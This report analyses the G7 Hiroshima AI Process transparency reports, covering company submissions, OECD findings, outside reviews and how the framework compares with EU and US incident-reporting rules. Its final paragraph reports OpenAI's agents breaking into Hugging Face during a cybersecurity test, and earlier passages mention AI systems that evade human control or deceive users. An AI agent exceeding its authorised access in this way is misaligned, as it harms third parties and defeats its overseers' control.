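The OECD asked about tests of a finished system, but KDDI, one of Japan's largest telecoms companies, replied with two sentences about reviewing plans. According to KDDI's *Transparency Report* (2025), its internal auditors hold interviews to assess whether an AI system is appropriate, using answers to a checklist from the planning phase. The company also consults an advisory board of outside experts when needed. KDDI does test its systems, and under the next theme it mentioned trials in an environment separate from its commercial one, and examples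 of test methods for each item on the checklist. It did not describe any of the tests or their results.

The third answer came from Data Privacy and AI, the German consultancy. "My organization is a consulting company," its founder or manager wrote in the firm's *Transparency Report* (2025), which refers to testing tools such as another firm's "Orthrus". The respondent answered "not applicable" to a later question about secure testing environments because it was not a developer. Much of the rest is advice the consultancy gives its clients. The report is candid, but it probably reveals little about compliance with a code for organisations that develop advanced AI.

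Small and medium-sized firms that make software had more to report than a consultancy. KYP.ai, which had between 50 and 249 employees, wrote in its *Transparency Report* (2025) that it attacks each new version of its software with standard security tools before customers receive it, and does the same with new cloud servers. It also runs an exact copy of the product in-house. These checks are sensible for any software company, but they are mostly designed to find ways for an intruder to break in, and a model can give harmful or false answers without any intruder.

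Size does not determine how much a company writes, either. Anthropic's *Transparency Report* (2025) answers the testing question with one sentence, which refers readers to a section of the company's Transparency Hub, a website with its safety documents. Most of its other answers take the same form. Anthropic may well have published as much about testing as OpenAI, but the details are on a site that the company can change at any time, so the report is a poor record of what Anthropic was doing in April 2025.

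### What the OECD found in the 2025 reports

The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?*, published in September 2025, is the main attempt to summarise the answers and covers the first 20 reports. The term "AI developers" is a little loose, since Data Privacy and AI filed one of the 20. The OECD's summary of ten findings, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, mostly refers to "many", "most" or "a small number" of participants and gives no counts for individual practices.

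The OECD found that participants were concerned about different risks and assessed them in different ways. Organisations generally combined measurements with expert judgement and drew on outside frameworks such as the OECD's principles and the EU's AI Act. Larger technology companies paid more attention to risks to society as a whole and had more advanced evaluation methods, while others concentrated on particular applications. Developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds that would trigger extra safeguards, such as OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" ratings.

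The individual reports differed on basic terms such as "unreasonable risks", so one company could class a risk as unreasonable while another treated it as ordinary. KYP.ai defined unreasonable risks as those specific to AI that available technical or governance measures cannot adequately control, and included discriminatory bias among them. KDDI did not define the term and sorted risks by how the system is used, while Data Privacy and AI started from the categories in the EU's AI Act.

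Many organisations told the OECD that they used red teaming and AI-assisted tools to find weaknesses. They also reported testing in secure environments, releasing systems in stages, filtering training data and moderating what their systems produce. A small number were looking into the security of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do most intellectual work. The answers to the testing question suggest some caution in grouping organisations together, because adversarial testing included both penetration tests on a server and months of work by 100 outside experts, which do not provide the same assurance.

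Incident handling was becoming more organised, according to the OECD. Companies had response plans, specialist committees and oversight by their boards, and were more willing to share lessons from failures. OpenAI, Anthropic, KDDI, KYP.ai and Data Privacy and AI all answered yes to the question on using incident reports to identify risks. Their written answers on related questions had much less in common:

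- OpenAI pays outsiders who find security flaws and has a form for reporting unexpected behaviour by its models.
- Anthropic had signed an agreement with other members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information about threats and vulnerabilities.
- KDDI takes reports through its general contact form and had no rewards for people who disclose problems.
- KYP.ai follows alerts from its suppliers and the OECD's public database of AI incidents.
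- Data Privacy and AI did not share information about incidents with others "at the moment", for lack of any infrastructure for doing so in its country.

Only some of these practices come close to the incident reporting the code asks for, and a count of "yes" answers would not have shown the difference.

The OECD found the clearest gap in content labelling. Most organisations told people when AI was involved, through their policies or product design. Far fewer had technical ways to mark the content itself, such as watermarks, cryptographic signatures or content credentials (records attached to a file that show where it came from). Larger companies were trying these out, but adoption remained limited.

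The individual reports fit this finding well. OpenAI had adopted the content credentials of C2PA, an industry standard. Anthropic reminded users at sign-up and during conversations that they were dealing with an AI system. KDDI was researching watermarks for images but had not deployed any. When asked whether it used labels or watermarks, Data Privacy and AI replied, "no, not yet. How can we find the standards?" The code asks for such tools only where feasible, so a company without them has not necessarily departed from it.

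The OECD also found that companies serving consumers tended to publish documents about their models, while companies selling to other businesses disclosed information mainly in contracts. KYP.ai, for example, makes security test results and risk assessments available on request to customers, but not to the public. Organisations worked regularly with academics and governments, and less with civil society groups.

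In its press release, the OECD (2025) announced that leading AI developers were "taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. They may have been, and some of the steps are documented elsewhere, but the OECD based its analysis on the companies' own descriptions and did not check them. It therefore established only that leading developers report taking such steps, and that their reports contain much less detail on labelling than on risk assessment.

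### AI agents in the 2026 reports

The OECD has not yet published its full analysis of the version 2.0 reports, but its staff have begun to publish early results. The most detailed so far cover the 26 of the first 31 reporting organisations that build or deploy AI agents. According to OECD staff, some have only a few agents for internal research, while at least one has put agent features into thousands of product releases. The uses include customer service, legal research, healthcare and online marketplaces.

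| Practice reported | Organisations, out of 26 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Specific practices to identify risks from agents | 20 | 77% |
| Agents covered in risk management over a system's life | 16 | 62% |
| Assessment of the whole system as well as the model | 8 | 31% |

The last row matters most for safety. If a language model gets an account number wrong in a chat window, somebody can correct it, but if the same model is connected to a payment system, it may send money to the wrong account. Testing the model alone would not reveal this danger, which depends on what the agent can reach and what it may do without asking. The eight organisations reported looking at the agent's tools, the data and memory available to it, the other systems it connects to, and the work and settings in which people use it. Their methods included reviewing the system's design and working out in advance how an attack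 or failure might unfold.

This takes some expertise, but apparently not a large staff. One of the eight organisations has fewer than ten employees and checks what each AI tool can connect to and "what it could do without human action".

The other 18 may also assess whole systems but not have described it. Even so, the form asks directly about agents, and six of the 26 organisations that use or build them reported no specific practice for identifying the risks. Filing is voluntary, so the organisations that filed are probably more interested in AI governance than most. Among companies that use agents and have never filed a report, the share that assesses the whole system could easily be lower than 31 per cent.

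## How outside reviewers judged the reports

The OECD does not check whether the reports are accurate, so outside researchers have had to judge their value. Bogen and colleagues published the most complete review in January 2026. They thought the framework was worth keeping and found that it helped the companies that filled it in. But they found most answers too general for readers to compare companies or verify their claims.

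### The Brookings and Center for Democracy & Technology review

The team read the 24 reports filed by late November 2025, collected 110 survey responses, and interviewed people from civil society, large AI companies and the group that designed the framework. Earlier studies had relied on companies that took part. This one also sought out people who knew little about the framework and organisations that knew it well but had not filed a report.

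The survey used a convenience sample of people who answered the team's appeals on LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels. Researchers were the largest group. The results therefore cannot represent the AI industry as a whole. Still, it is informative that about half the respondents had heard of the framework without knowing it in detail, because people who ignored the survey probably know even less.

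Brookings discloses that Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which had all filed reports, are unrestricted donors, and says that donations did not influence the findings. One author, Joshua Meltzer, worked on the review as a senior fellow at Brookings and had moved to a policy job at Amazon Web Services by the time it was published. There is little sign that these ties softened the review, since its sharpest criticism is of the largest developers. However, none of its recommendations would make reporting compulsory.

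The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages and differed in scope. Thirteen organisations wrote about practices across the whole company, ten others covered both company practices and particular models, and one focused on models. Eight wrote mainly as developers and six mainly as deployers. A customer comparing two suppliers might find company policies in one report and an account of how a single model was tested in the other.

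About a third of the organisations relied heavily on links. Some used them to add detail. Others used them instead of an answer, which was most common among large firms with a lot of published material. Bogen and colleagues found it paradoxical that companies under intense public scrutiny, with ample staff to write full answers, may give less detail and "curate transparency through managed documentation ecosystems". Anthropic's 2025 report fits this description.

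The questionnaire was partly to blame. Many questions in version 1 were in effect yes-or-no questions, so a company could reply that it had a privacy policy without explaining how it hides personal details in training data or stops a model from revealing what people have typed into it.

Even the fuller answers were hard to verify. Organisations described red teaming, in which they attack their own models before release, but rarely gave error rates or benchmark results, such as how often the attacks succeeded. Most did not separate measures already in use from those they were planning or trying out.

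The reports' weaknesses varied by type of business. Telecoms operators and IT services firms managed AI through their existing committees and security rules, and had little to report on the dangers of the most advanced models. Small developers often described their testing well but gave little detail about who was in charge. A few firms used the report partly as advertising.

Bogen and colleagues also found that fewer than half of the 17 bodies on the task force that advised on the framework had filed a report. The number is eight if Google's report also covers Google DeepMind, which had its own seat on the task force. Meta and Mistral AI, which helped shape the questions, had less excuse for not filing than SaferAI and France's metrology laboratory, which do not sell advanced AI.

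The review still credits the framework's company-wide reports with offering information that other documents lack. They can show who assesses risks, who can escalate a problem and whether the board is involved, which a business customer may want to know before signing a contract. A model card, the usual document published with a new model, covers only one system.

Besides opening the framework to more countries and tailoring it to each organisation's role and size, the team recommended that:

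- the OECD publish short examples of good answers and set some minimum expectations;
- companies answer in the report itself, even if this means copying text from elsewhere, and explain any links;
- companies state which parts of a report an outsider has audited, who did it, when, and what they found;
- readers be able to filter reports by the type and size of organisation;
- updates follow major events, such as a jump in capability or a serious incident, rather than a fixed calendar;
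- governments and large customers consider giving credit for good reports when they award contracts or funding.

The proposal on audits is modest, since a company with no audit would only have to leave the space blank, but it would let readers tell which answers someone had checked.

### Why companies filed, and why they disliked rankings

*Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) describes interviews with staff from 11 of the first 19 organisations to file. Seven of the companies were Japanese and four were American (Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce). Most of the interviewees had drafted their company's report, and all spoke anonymously and in a personal capacity. Anthropic and the small European firms did not take part, and the researchers did not interview companies that had never filed, so the study cannot explain why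 Meta did not file a report.

The companies wrote for different readers. Some wanted recognition from the G7 and the OECD. Others hoped to show governments that they were ready for regulation, and perhaps to influence it. Companies that sell to other businesses wrote for their customers' engineers and compliance officers, and some companies wrote for the public, including shareholders and students looking for jobs. These differences explain much of the unevenness that Bogen and colleagues later found.

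Many interviewees said that writing the report had been useful inside the company, because collecting answers from several departments made people agree on who was responsible for what. Some companies mostly rearranged material they had already published, while others had to gather new information. Several Japanese companies struggled to explain the exercise to the departments concerned. The internal benefit is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from the people who did the work, and neither study measured whether companies managed their risks better afterwards.

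The sharpest disagreement was over scoring. At a meeting in Tokyo on 3 June 2025, the researchers showed participants a set of evaluation criteria and a sample ranking, and some objected strongly. Ema and colleagues largely accepted the objection. They argued that simple scores would discourage companies from volunteering and ignore differences between industries and cultures. They also cited Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. They preferred to treat a report as a "credit for transparency efforts" and to leave audits to other schemes.

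The point about volunteers is strong as long as companies are free to stay away. But the objection came from a meeting attended mostly by people whose reports would be ranked, and doing without comparisons also has a drawback. Bogen and colleagues point out that a company with strong practices gains little reputation from its report if readers cannot tell it from a weaker company's, and that companies may resist comparison for fear of exposing gaps. If every report earns the same credit, companies still have a reason to file, but much less reason to make their reports good.

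### Credit in the AI Safety Index

At least one prominent rating gives companies credit for filing a report. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the non-profit Future of Life Institute assesses nine leading AI companies, includes Hiroshima reporting among its 37 indicators. It lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as having made a "Substantive Submission" and the other six (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Meta, Mistral, xAI and Z.ai) as having made none.

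The three companies that filed also had the best overall grades, a C+ and two Cs, but their reports can explain very little of this. Hiroshima reporting is one of ten indicators in one of six subject areas, and the expert graders could give it whatever weight they liked. The indicator records whether a company participated, so Anthropic's links and OpenAI's long answers received the same label. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before any of the three had filed under version 2.0, and their earlier reports were by then more than a year old. The institute also says the Chinese companies are absent because they are not based in a G7 country, but the rules don't require that, and companies from India and Romania have filed.

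A more direct question can bring out information that few companies would volunteer in an open text box. When the institute asked in its own survey about notifying governments of serious incidents, OpenAI answered that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body.

The Future of Life Institute's index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to agreed danger limits. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement. Three of the four companies had filed Hiroshima reports, so filing evidently does not hold a company to its other commitments. Yearly reports could still help outsiders notice such a retreat if companies included their commitments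 in them.

### Version 2.0 against the complaints

Some of the complaints predate the framework. In May 2024, before the OECD's first pilot, the legal scholars Hiroki Habuka and David Socol de la Osa argued in *Shaping Global AI Governance*, a Microsoft-funded paper for the Washington think tank CSIS, that the Code of Conduct was too vague to be useful guidance. They wanted a shared glossary, a list of typical risks and standard formats for transparency and incident reports. They also proposed certifying high-risk systems, auditing them repeatedly and giving people harmed by AI a quick, cheap way to seek redress. The G7 and the OECD have since supplied a standard format for reports, but no certification, audits or redress.

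Version 2.0 deals best with the complaints about format, since its guidance for each role and its tick boxes make reports easier to compare. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), calls this an improvement but points out that the form has no question about which AI risks an organisation is exposed to, or which safeguard addresses which risk. Some of the boxes mention particular dangers, and one question covers uses that could pose intolerable risk, but a company could still complete the form without naming any risk it faces or explaining how it reduces that risk.

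Suppose a bank reports that it monitors its AI agents and requires human approval for sensitive actions. These are sensible safeguards, but an outsider cannot judge whether they are the right ones unless the bank says which risks it is worried about, such as fraud, leaked customer data or unfair lending.

The MIT team coded public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies, including Hiroshima reports where they found them. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 described some kind of safeguard, but they rarely tied it to a specific risk. Among companies that develop general-purpose AI, 85 per cent acknowledged the risk of discrimination and only 15 per cent the risk of misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. The sample leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not listed, so the 15 per cent figure may not hold for the developers that write most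 about misalignment. Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design but did not influence the analysis, according to the team.

| What reviewers asked for | Who asked | Under version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| A standard format for reports | CSIS | Met in version 1; more structured now |
| Guidance suited to each role | Bogen and colleagues | Largely met |
| Shared definitions | CSIS, Ema and colleagues | Companies still define "unreasonable" risk themselves |
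| Outside audits | CSIS | Not required |
| Each safeguard matched to a risk | Saeri and colleagues | Not required |

The last change would probably be the easiest to make. Saeri and colleagues point to a model in ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, under which an organisation lists every control and justifies including it or leaving it out. Adding a column for the risk each control addresses would give readers most of the information they lack.

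### The business case and the call for law

Companies have mostly defended the framework as a way to avoid many different sets of rules. Business at OECD, which represents business at the OECD, published its *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework (HAIP)* (2025) the day before the first deadline. It called the framework a "promising potential tool" for coherent global governance and welcomed the common format and the prospect of compatible rules across borders. It also stressed that reporting was voluntary and at each organisation's discretion.

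Paula Goldman, who heads ethical AI use at Salesforce, made a bolder claim in *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, published on the OECD's site in July 2026. She named regulatory fragmentation as a main obstacle to responsible AI adoption. Salesforce was among the first companies to file and contributed to version 2.0. Her claim of a competitive advantage seems premature, though. A report can win customers only if they know it exists and understand why it matters, and several of Ema and colleagues' interviewees said that neither their own organisations nor outsiders understood the framework's significance well.

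CAIDP, which belongs to the Partners' Community, called the first reports "a meaningful step toward greater public accountability" in June 2025, but also wanted binding law. It asked G7 leaders to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, ban AI technologies that violate human rights, and require the termination of systems that evade human control.

Climate reporting offers some evidence that mandatory disclosure changes what companies do. Saeri and colleagues cite research showing that British listed companies cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 8 per cent relative to European peers after the government made them report emissions in their annual reports. They see voluntary AI reporting as an early stage of the same development, since climate reporting also began with scattered voluntary disclosures. The comparison is limited because emissions can be measured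 in tonnes, while the risk that a model will deceive its users has no such unit.

The practical argument for the voluntary framework is that companies and governments already support it. *How Canada Can Advance International AI Governance at the G7*, published by Tech Policy Press, called the framework imperfect but found no other transparency initiative with the same structure and backing, especially from the United States and its leading developers.

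### What a public report adds to legal duties

Some large developers now have legal duties on the same subjects, and the questions overlap considerably with European rules. Ségerie and Salter report a CeSIA comparison in which a little under half of the questions in version 2.0 have a reasonable match in EU law, about a third share only a topic with the EU rules, and a fifth have no EU counterpart.

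The Hiroshima code of conduct and EU law have influenced each other. CSIS's *Advancing the Hiroshima AI Process Code of Conduct* reports that members of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act said the code had directly inspired some sections of the Act. Hersey (2025) noted in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?* that the first companies to report cited EU legislation as a source of their approach to AI governance.

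Hiroshima reports are useful mainly because anyone can read them, whereas much of what the law requires goes to regulators. Saeri and colleagues explain that the AI Act requires technical documents for the authorities and notices to people using a system, but does not make companies publish the AI risks they face or create. California keeps developers' reports of critical safety incidents confidential. The framework also includes consultancies, small software firms and telecoms operators that laws on the most advanced models do not cover, and it collects reports from companies in Tokyo, Paris and San Francisco in one place.

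Habuka and Socol de la Osa suggested in their CSIS paper that private contracts could refer to the code and that courts could consider it in liability cases. A company's report would then be useful evidence of what it had claimed to do.

A voluntary report cannot set a deadline or compel an answer, and the difference is plainest when something goes wrong. The Future of Life Institute summarises the rules on serious incidents:

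- Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, and send updates every four weeks until the matter is resolved.
- California's law allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
- New York's RAISE Act has the same 24-hour rule and otherwise allows 72 hours.

These duties apply even if a company has not written them into its own policies. An organisation filing a Hiroshima report describes its general arrangements for incidents, possibly a year after an incident has happened.

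Regulators can also ask further questions. The European Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, as Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. A reader who finds a vague answer in a Hiroshima report can only write to the company, which might not reply.

The EU AI Act also has gaps in its reporting rules. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, concluded that the Act required OpenAI to report this incident but might not cover similar ones in future. A company could describe such an incident in its next Hiroshima report, but the framework doesn't require it to.
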